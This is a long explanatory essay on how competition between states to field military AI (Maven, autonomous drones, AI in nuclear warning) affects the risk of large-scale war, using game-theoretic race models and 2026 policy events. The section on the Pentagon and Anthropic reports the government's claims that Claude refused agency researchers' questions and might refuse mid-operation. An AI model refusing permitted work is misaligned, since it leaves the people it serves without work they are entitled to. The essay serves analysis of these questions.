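# How competition to field military AI affects the risk of large-scale war

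## What military AI is and how its use could affect war

Military AI is the machine-learning and other AI systems that armed forces use to sense, analyse, advise, steer or strike. The term covers both a program that sorts satellite photographs and a drone that picks its own target, so a general statement about its dangers tends to be true of only some systems. In a 2025 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer point out that all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their nuclear forces while investing in military AI. That overlap is one reason analysts connect the technology with large-scale war, meaning war between major or nuclear-armed states that could kill millions.

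### Decision-support systems

A decision-support system is software that gives commanders assessments, targets or options and leaves the decision to them. Descriptive software arranges data into a picture of the battlefield, predictive software estimates what will happen next, and prescriptive software recommends what to do. One product can do all three.

The best-documented example is the US military's Maven Smart System. The software company Palantir now builds the system, which grew out of a 2017 project to label drone footage automatically. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026), Maven draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Vision algorithms mark possible targets, friendly forces and no-strike zones, and another tool proposes a weapon for each target. Frank Whitworth,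 the head of the US agency that then oversaw Maven, said it could make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. One officer checking all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each. Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an example of what human responsibility for a strike involves when software helps plan it. Analysts ask the software for targets in their area. It combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts to produce a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in position, and the new option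 involves a bomb with a larger blast radius. A commander and a military lawyer then weigh the added danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. People make the decision, but they work from a list, ranking and estimates that the software has already produced.

Much then depends on how they treat the advice. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion means relying on it less than its accuracy warrants. An officer with this aversion might dismiss a correct warning that a convoy is civilian.

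### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The official US definition, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is nearly the same. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank is too broad, so a drone that hunts for any tank of a given model is autonomous even if an officer specified the model.

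Such weapons are older than modern AI. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radar emitters and destroys them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observes that the Harpy arguably meets the US definition. It can find a working radar by the signal the radar emits. Machine vision matters here mainly because it extends autonomous attack to targets that emit no such signal, such as trucks and soldiers.

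A weapon with a human "in the loop" cannot attack until a person approves the target. With a human "on the loop", which the Pentagon calls "operator-supervised", the weapon can attack on its own while a person watches and can stop it. The same machine can often run either way. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission under supervision, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target. A change of orders could switch such a drone between the two modes, and an outside observer might not notice.

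Some military writers reject the phrases altogether. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, objects that "loop" language implies a continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack, since nobody steers an ordinary artillery shell after firing it. On this view, the human judgment that matters comes before launch. US policy is close to that position. It prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, but designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and many new systems need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review the policy within 90 days. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons. The Turkish outlet Anews reported that states meeting in Geneva in November 2026 gave an expert group two more years to work on a text and left open whether it would be binding.

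### AI in nuclear command and control

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, communication links, people and procedures that leaders rely on to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. AI could be used in several parts of this system, from detecting a missile launch to advising a president.

Missile warning is an example already in operation. Fountaine, Isler and Kane (2026), presenting for the Space Force in *Acquiring Minds Episode 14*, describe FORGE, a US programme that provides early missile warning and attack notifications to American and allied forces. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes US warning systems as semi-automated: software helps to detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. Machine learning is a newer addition. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing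 software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile.

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that the Pentagon has given nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though work continues on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In November 2024, China and the United States publicly agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. SIPRI found in 2025 that just over half of the nuclear-armed states had made an explicit commitment of this sort. A commitment to keep the final decision in human hands does not settle how much software may shape the warnings that inform it.

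### What five countries field

As of late 2026, the United States has the most visible record of using military AI. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that every US combatant command has Maven and that its users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, a period that included the war with Iran. Just Security found neither a report that the US military has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon nor an official denial. Russia began using the V2U in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence describes it as an attack drone that can find, select and strike targets with no operator, even where jamming cuts radio links, though this account comes from Russia's enemy. According to a think-tank analysis relayed by SoylentNews (2026), Russia also feeds battlefield data into the AI platforms Platform-GNS and Avtomat. Ukraine's drones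 in Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, could correct their course after losing radio contact and identify targets by onboard vision, but operators chose the final target groups. Israel has had the Harpy for three decades, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways list Gaza among the places where states have used AI decision support. China invests heavily in military AI, but its use is the hardest to describe because it has fought no recent war in which outsiders could watch its systems work, and governments guard such capabilities closely. For all five countries, public information often fails to establish how much a human did in a given attack.

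### Deterrence, stability and escalation

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by convincing the potential attacker that its losses would outweigh its gains. Between nuclear powers, it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers provide this capability because an enemy struggles to find them all at once.

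Crisis stability is the situation in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. If each side trusts its second strike, meaning its ability to retaliate after being attacked, neither needs to hurry. Crisis stability can fail even when nobody wants war. A government that believes its missiles are about to be destroyed may fire them while it still can, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to strike even earlier. AI could affect crisis stability by helping to locate hidden forces, and a government may also act on the fear that AI has located its own.

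Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and analysts sort it by what the people in charge intended:

- Deliberate escalation is a choice. A state that is losing a conventional war might use a nuclear weapon to halt the enemy's advance.
- Inadvertent escalation comes from a chosen act with an unforeseen effect. Some satellites warn of both nuclear and conventional attack, so a cyberattack that one side means as a conventional move could look to the other like the opening of a nuclear strike.
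- Accidental escalation follows from an act that nobody in command chose, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised launch.

The categories overlap somewhat. A leader who orders a launch because of a false alarm has chosen to launch, yet SIPRI counts mistaken actions as accidental. The categories are still useful because their remedies differ. Better engineering may prevent a malfunction, but it does little to stop a leader who knowingly takes a risk.

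### From competition to large-scale war

The claim that AI competition makes a large war more likely is really a chain of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Competition between states affects which military AI systems they field and how well they test them. In what is known as the security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety can make its rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind. Garcia warns in *AI in military decision-making* that the drive to adopt AI risks systems being deployed before they are sufficiently tested. Events in the United States give this warning some support. When US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, he complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.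 The command was still taking shape two months later, when an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, which surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. These gaps are real, but the sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and understaffing can have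 causes other than fear of China. Rivalry can also improve testing, because an army that expects a capable enemy to jam and deceive its drones has a strong motive to find their faults first.

The second link is that the AI systems in service change the chance that a war starts. Agahi describes how AI could lower it. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or recognise that a warning came from a faulty sensor. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. But judging whether a launch is an attack depends on political context that the software may lack. Garcia adds that if machines quicken the pace of a crisis, leaders may feel compelled to authorise a response before they understand what is happening. Whether AI gives leaders more or less time to think will depend partly on how they use the time it saves.

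Third, the same systems change the chance that a war grows large once it has begun. Faster targeting could cause a local fight to cross a rival's threshold for escalation before diplomats can act, and strikes on equipment that serves both conventional and nuclear forces could draw a nuclear reply. But a commander with an accurate picture of the battlefield can also better avoid such equipment and spare civilians whose deaths would bring demands for revenge.

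Evidence for one link does not establish the others. Proof that a ministry rushed a targeting program into service would not show that the program makes war more likely, and an experiment in which an AI adviser recommends escalation does not measure how often crises begin. The effects can even cancel out. Suppose, for illustration, that two powers have a 10% chance of going to war in some decade, and that such a war has a 10% chance of growing large. The chance of a large war is then 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. If AI raised the chance of war to 15% but cut the chance of growth to 6%, the chance of a large war would fall slightly, to 0.15 × 0.06, or 0.9%, even though war itself had become 50% more likely.

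### Expected value

Small probabilities of very large losses are hard to compare by intuition. Expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, gives a common measure. Suppose a government must choose between two plans:

- Plan A loses 1,000 lives for certain: 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 expected deaths.
- Plan B has a 1% chance of losing 1,000,000 lives and otherwise loses none: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths.

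By this measure, Plan B is ten times worse, although it has a 99% chance of killing nobody. The same calculation applies to the invented figures above. If a large war would kill 10 million people, lowering its probability from 1% to 0.9% saves 10,000 lives in expectation, before subtracting deaths from the additional smaller wars. The method suits utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone equally. Critics worry that it leads to fanaticism, the view that any chance of a large enough gain or loss, however tiny, can outweigh a certain moderate one.

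## Models of why rivals field AI weapons early

### The security dilemma

The security dilemma arises because states can see one another's weapons but have to guess at one another's intentions. No higher authority can enforce a promise to stay peaceful, so a cautious government plans for what its rival could do, whatever the rival says it intends. All of the states can end up with more weapons and no more safety. The problem is worst when a weapon serves attack as well as defence, and when outsiders cannot tell how its owner has set it up.

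Military AI is often both usable for attack as well as defence and hard for rivals to inspect. Drones that could repel an invasion of an island could also support one. A defence ministry that cannot tell whether its rival's drones wait for an operator to approve each target may assume they do not and let its own drones attack without approval, which confirms the rival's fears.

A government may field AI weapons early out of fear, but one that wants to seize territory would do so even if nobody threatened it. Reassuring such a government would not change its plans, though reassurance can calm a government that is acting out of fear.

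### The fielding decision as a game

Suppose two rival states have each built an AI weapon that needs two more years of testing. Each can finish testing or field the weapon now. If both wait, the balance between them does not change. If only one fields early, it gains a lead. If both do, neither leads, and both depend on weapons they do not fully understand.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, offer a simple way to put numbers on this choice. Their model concerns two powers that have agreed to limit AI development and might secretly cheat, so it fits weapons only loosely, but the choice has the same shape. It uses four quantities:

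- U(cooperate) is the value to a state of both sides holding back, which they set at 1.
- U(win) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe.
- P(catastrophe) is the chance that an unrestrained race ends in disaster for both sides, which includes a destructive war between them.
- P(win if first) is the chance that the first state to break ranks goes on to win.

Losing the race counts as 0, the same as a catastrophe. A state then gains by breaking ranks when:

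P(win if first) × (1 − P(catastrophe)) × U(win) > U(cooperate)

Suppose winning is worth 2 and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. If the first state to field has a 70% chance of winning, fielding first is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12, more than the 1 it would get from mutual restraint. With a 60% chance of winning, fielding first is worth 0.96, which is less than restraint. When both field early, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.8. The table gives the payoffs to State A at 70%, with the 60% figures in brackets where they differ. State B faces the same choice with the roles reversed.

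| | B holds back | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1 | 0.48 (0.64) |
| A fields early | 1.12 (0.96) | 0.8 |

At 70% the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by fielding early, whatever the other does. If B holds back, A gets 1.12 by fielding early and 1 by holding back. If B fields early, A gets 0.8 by fielding early and 0.48 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both field early and get 0.8, although each would get 1 if both held back. Even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint gains by fielding early, so trust does not solve the problem. A remedy has to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing early fielding or detecting it sooner.

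At 60% the game becomes a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or either can settle for a hare alone. A now does best by matching B's choice. Both holding back is stable and so is both fielding early, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it is more than 80% confident that B will. At exactly 80%, either choice is worth 0.928. Two states that both prefer mutual restraint can therefore still race because neither is confident enough in the other. Reassurance can remedy this, though it would not in a prisoner's dilemma.

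Small changes in the assumptions can turn one game into the other. Aarne and Petrie think it reasonable to value winning at no more than 1.5 and to put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. Restraint is then stable unless the first to defect has at least a 74% chance of winning. But they concede that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe. If defeat is worth 0.2 instead of 0, the value of fielding first in the 60% case rises from 0.96 to 1.024, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Governments cannot measure any of these values and probabilities well, so they may not know which game they are in.

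### How number, enmity and information change the risk

A model that gives states only two options cannot show how much testing they skip. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats safety as a matter of degree and allows any number of competitors. Its model describes teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but is also meant for other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

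Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. When μ is high, capability affects the outcome more than skimping on safety does. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

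In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety, s, by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But with n teams, it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. Teams keep lowering safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can gain by changing its choice alone. The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

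Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
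| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity generally make disaster more likely, and knowing rivals' capabilities can too. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the best team always wins, and it takes only as much risk as it must to stop the runner-up from trying to overtake it. Its safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, but one that is only 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1 and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, can't tell when the race is close. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

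The model is more useful for the direction of these effects than for the percentages, because it assumes one winner and one total disaster. Armies field many systems over many years and can learn from small failures.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to show that sharing the prize makes a race safer. Suppose the winner must give half its gains to causes that every team regards as 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity then has 62.5% of its former effect, and the leader that was 0.5 ahead at full enmity raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.8. The idea suits companies, which can donate profits, better than armies, because a military advantage is valuable only while the rival lacks it.

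### Leaders and laggards

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to introduce a powerful military technology that could cause a disaster for all of them. Each state trades off the technology's safety against its performance. The model adds a variable for how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. In the model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

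Emery-Xu and colleagues also qualify the finding that knowing about rivals' capabilities is harmful. States that learn about each other's capabilities may find a wide gap and compete less, or find a narrow one and cut safety drastically to win. They conclude that a race in which everyone's capabilities are public is usually less risky than one in which each state knows only its own.

A state that is behind must decide whether to use a risky technology before anyone has learned to control it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard waits until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if the laggard is not very capable. If the rivals are highly adversarial, the laggard may not wait. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants chose unsafe development more often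 when they were behind, and that they also responded to their opponent's previous move. The idealised game leaves out the institutions that decide whether a real weapon is ready, but the result is consistent with the idea that competition, and not only a taste for risk, leads people to neglect safety.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a mutual pause on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller and when neither side is sure that the technology can be built. If states are sure that it can, and do not much fear a catastrophe, the leader becomes overconfident and the laggard becomes desperate, and might even consider a preventive attack. Doubt about whether the technology is possible would do less to sustain a pause on drones, since states already know that drones work.

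Rivals might avoid a race by making a trade. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without outside enforcement because each side loses something if it ends. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is the right size.

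### When safer technology increases the danger

Making a dangerous technology safer reduces the danger if states behave as before. But they may respond by moving faster, because the improvement lets them do so at the same risk, much as better brakes let a driver speed up.

Under Aarne and Petrie's condition, making a race safer can backfire. Suppose that winning is worth 2, the first to field has a 70% chance of winning, and a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. Fielding first is then worth 0.7 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.84, which is less than holding back is worth, so two states that trust each other can hold back. If researchers halve the risk to 20%, fielding first is worth 1.12, which is more than holding back is worth. The states then race, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 20%.

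This happens only if fear of the technology was holding the states back. If they were already racing, the same research would simply have cut the risk from 40% to 20%. If the first mover were certain to win, the risk would have to exceed 1 − 1/U(win), here 50%, to deter it. (Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/U(win), which is the same only when U(win) is 2.) Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result for two firms that share a risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a low risk sustains perpetual racing in their model, and a high risk rules it out.

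### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre objected to the term "arms race" in a 2021 essay, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Scholars usually reserve the term for rivals that build up their forces unusually fast in response to one another, and Scharre argued that spending on military AI was too small a part of defence budgets to fit that description. AI is also a general-purpose technology, so an army may adopt it for the same reasons that a bank does. Others use the term freely. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross for the Geneva conference of November 2026, refers to "an arms race to develop and deploy new technologies of warfare".

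A judgment about budgets in 2021 cannot settle what is happening in 2026, when Maven's users doubled in nine months and the Pentagon announced a command for autonomous warfare. Still, fast adoption does not prove that a rival caused it. Budgets are also a poor measure of what the models describe, because a state can skip a test without spending more, so the objection weakens the models less than it might seem. Scharre similarly warned that believing in an arms race could itself lead militaries to cut corners on testing. Whether past arms races led to war is a separate, statistical question.

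### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed limits on the military's use of Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic had kept mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons out of its Pentagon contracts, but the Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In late February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but argued that current AI was not reliable enough to power them. He added that the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research to make such systems more reliable.

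Before Amodei's statement appeared, Pentagon spokesman Parnell argued that Anthropic's limits could jeopardise military operations and put troops at risk. Common Dreams quoted him as saying "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred the company's products from the department's supply chain as a security risk, a label Amodei had said was reserved for US adversaries.

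Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a California judge ruled against the government under one statute and found that it had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a different statute. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had presented evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had claimed a potential operation would break its terms of use. The judges found it reasonable to fear that the model might refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation. In his February statement, Amodei had denied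 that the company ever objected to particular operations.

The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products, MeriTalk reported in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request.

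The case fits the models in one respect. Amodei reported that the Pentagon would contract only with AI companies that accepted any lawful use, so a company that insists on more caution loses business to less cautious competitors, and the state's choice barely changes. But the dispute is weak evidence that fear of a rival drives early fielding. The Pentagon's stated concern was who controls its operations, and a state with no serious rival could have the same concern. The right to any lawful use also leaves the Pentagon free to test a weapon for as long as it likes before fielding it.

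### Pledges and talks

The clearest successes of restraint concern nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of the decision to use them, and China and the United States made a similar pledge when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2024. These promises were probably easy to make, since few leaders would want to hand that decision to software. They are still useful in a stag hunt, where each side needs to know that the other prefers restraint too.

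A promise to hold back is, by itself, weak evidence that a state will do so. In the 60% game, a state that secretly plans to field early gets 0.96 if its rival holds back and 0.8 if the rival does not, so it has reason to offer the same assurances as an honest state. The talks that the United States and China held in May 2026 have the same problem unless they lead to commitments that each side can check.

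Autonomous weapons are a harder case, because states expect real military gains from them. The Geneva conference of November 2026 met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. An expert group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript, and had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules. Political support also looked broad. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations, Anews reported.

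But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Brazil and six other countries tried and failed to open negotiations on a rule book, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and delegates replaced the word "negotiate" in the mandate with "develop", according to a Swiss radio and television report relayed by Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The result was the two-year extension mentioned earlier. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty remains possible.

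Leading military powers' opposition to a treaty could mean that they see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma or that they think existing law is sufficient, so one cannot tell from a government's vote which game it believes it is in. Supporters could negotiate a treaty in another forum where no state has a veto, but it would bind only the states that joined, which might not include those with the most advanced weapons.

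### Verification

Autonomy is harder to verify than the number of missile silos, which satellites can count, because it depends largely on software. A drone's owner could install different code the day after an inspection. Wreckage from an attack may not show whether a person approved the target. States also have good reason to refuse inspections, because an inspector who learns how a weapon recognises its targets may learn how to fool it.

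Aarne and Petrie propose to build verification into AI chips. A secure processor on each chip would let others check what the chip has done and what it will be able to do. International inspectors would watch the factories, track the chips and take apart a random sample. Inspectors who examined one in every 1,000 finished devices would have a 63% chance of picking at least one tampered device if 1,000 had been slipped into production. The scheme suits large data centres better than battlefields. Aarne and Petrie expect small amounts of unregistered computing power to escape it, and a drone needs far less computing power than training a leading AI model does.

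Even imperfect verification could change states' incentives if it catches a violation before the violator has built a decisive lead. If faster detection cuts the first mover's chance of winning from 70% to 60%, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which each state prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will also show restraint. The confidence required is 80% when the first mover's chance of winning is 60%, but only 40% when that chance falls to 55%. Poor monitoring makes mutual restraint harder. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms and finds that each firm facing a high risk of disaster prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. When the firms cannot monitor one another well, the result is a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the others will quit.

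An agreement that only detects violations can also collapse quickly, because both sides keep their computing power and could turn all of it to forbidden work at once after a violation. Chips that enforce the rules would slow such a breakout, but a state that got around them would gain a larger lead over rivals still bound by them. Inspections could even encourage corner-cutting if they revealed that two rivals were nearly level, as the race models suggest. Inspectors could reduce that danger by reporting whether a state has kept the rules without disclosing how good its weapons are.

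## Strategic arguments about AI and conventional war

Rivals can compete in arms for decades without fighting, so competition alone does not explain why they go to war. Strategists have offered several explanations of how competition could lead to a war that begins with conventional weapons, most of them based more on reasoning than on data. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article mainly about nuclear risk, acknowledges that the evidence for an empirical assessment does not exist yet. Readers can still examine each argument's assumptions and consider what observations would count against it.

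### War as a failed bargain

Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so both would gain by agreeing beforehand to the terms the fighting would have produced. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to do so. Suppose two states must divide $100. Either can instead start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. The set of such splits is called the bargaining range. Here, it includes every split that gives one state between $30 and $70 and the other the rest.

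Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational leaders might miss this range. They may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, which is a commitment problem. Or they may each know things about their own state's strength or resolve that they have a motive to hide or exaggerate. If AI makes war between rational states more likely, it should do so by shrinking the range or by making a deal within it harder to find or keep. Fearon's analysis leaves out leaders who are irrational, or who enjoy the gains of a war while others suffer the losses, though he accepts that such leaders matter.

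### Speed and the first strike

The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the fear of surprise attack with a burglar. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Applied to autonomous weapons, the argument is:

- Fast autonomous weapons can do severe damage before a defender responds, so attacking first brings a large advantage.
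- In a crisis, each government knows that its rival sees this advantage too.
- Each therefore has a reason to attack before the other does, even if both would prefer peace.

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, defend the first premise with the example of drone swarms. Small drones are cheap and can attack from many directions at once, and larger aircraft can carry them close to their targets. The Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 in October 2016. Each such drone could carry a few hundred grams at most, so a surprise attack would probably target leaders or delicate equipment such as antennas. In the talk *When Speed Kills*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz examined how autonomous weapons could affect arms races, deterrence and crisis stability. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, Horowitz sees a potentially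 "large risk" to crisis stability from conventional uses of autonomy, because fighting at machine speed can hasten defeat as well as victory. A 2020 RAND commentary reached a similar judgment about future confrontations between the United States and Russia.

Mutual fear of attack escalates less easily than the burglar story suggests. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether each side's fear of the other's fear could multiply a small initial danger. In the version printed in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) values peace at 1, a war in which both attack at once at 0, a successful surprise attack at 0.5 and suffering one at −0.5. If the rival has a known chance, P, of attacking irrationally or by mistake, then for a state that makes no such mistakes itself, holding back is worth (1 − P) − 0.5P and attacking is worth 0.5 × (1 − P). When P is 20%,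 holding back is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4. Attacking is better only when P exceeds 50%.

In general, the threshold is 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack and −h is the value of suffering one. If AI raised h from 0.5 to 0.8, the threshold would fall from 50% to 20%. Neither side attacks below the threshold and both attack above it, even if each also worries about the other's worries.

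A gradual spiral appears when both sides rely on imperfect warning systems. A system that misses fewer attacks usually raises more false alarms. A state that fears attack will accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more reason to fear attack and makes the same adjustment. The same reasoning applies to autonomous defences that return fire by themselves, because they combine a warning system with a weapon.

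History gives some reason to doubt that first-strike advantages cause wars alone. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons before that July. Fearon shows that no peaceful deal is stable if:

p(f) − p(s) > c(A) + c(B)

Here p(f) is a state's chance of winning if it attacks first, p(s) is its chance if it is attacked, and c(A) and c(B) are the two sides' costs of war as shares of the prize. In the $100 example the costs add up to 40%, so the advantage of attacking first would have to exceed 40 percentage points to rule out a peaceful deal. If State A has a 60% chance when it attacks and 45% when it defends, the range of deals it might reach shrinks from $30–$70 to $40–$65. A deal is still possible, but a smaller misjudgment could prevent it.

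Large field exercises could measure the advantage of attacking by having the same forces attack in some trials and defend in others. If the advantage were only a few percentage points, this argument would be weak, no matter how fast the weapons were.

### Machines reacting to machines

A war might also start without anyone choosing to attack. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms operating close together during a crisis. Each has to react to signs of an attack within a split second, because it may not survive if it waits. One side's software misidentifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame and responds, which triggers a response from the other side's software. People cannot intervene quickly enough, and the exchange turns the crisis into a war. Neither side can rehearse the encounter properly, since neither has the other's software.

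The main analogy in these arguments is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share indices and the share prices of important companies collapsed on the New York Stock Exchange. High-frequency trading by computers played an essential part. Circuit breakers, which suspend trading automatically, stopped the fall. A year later, the pricing programs of two sellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. In both cases, programs interacted to produce a result that none of their owners wanted.

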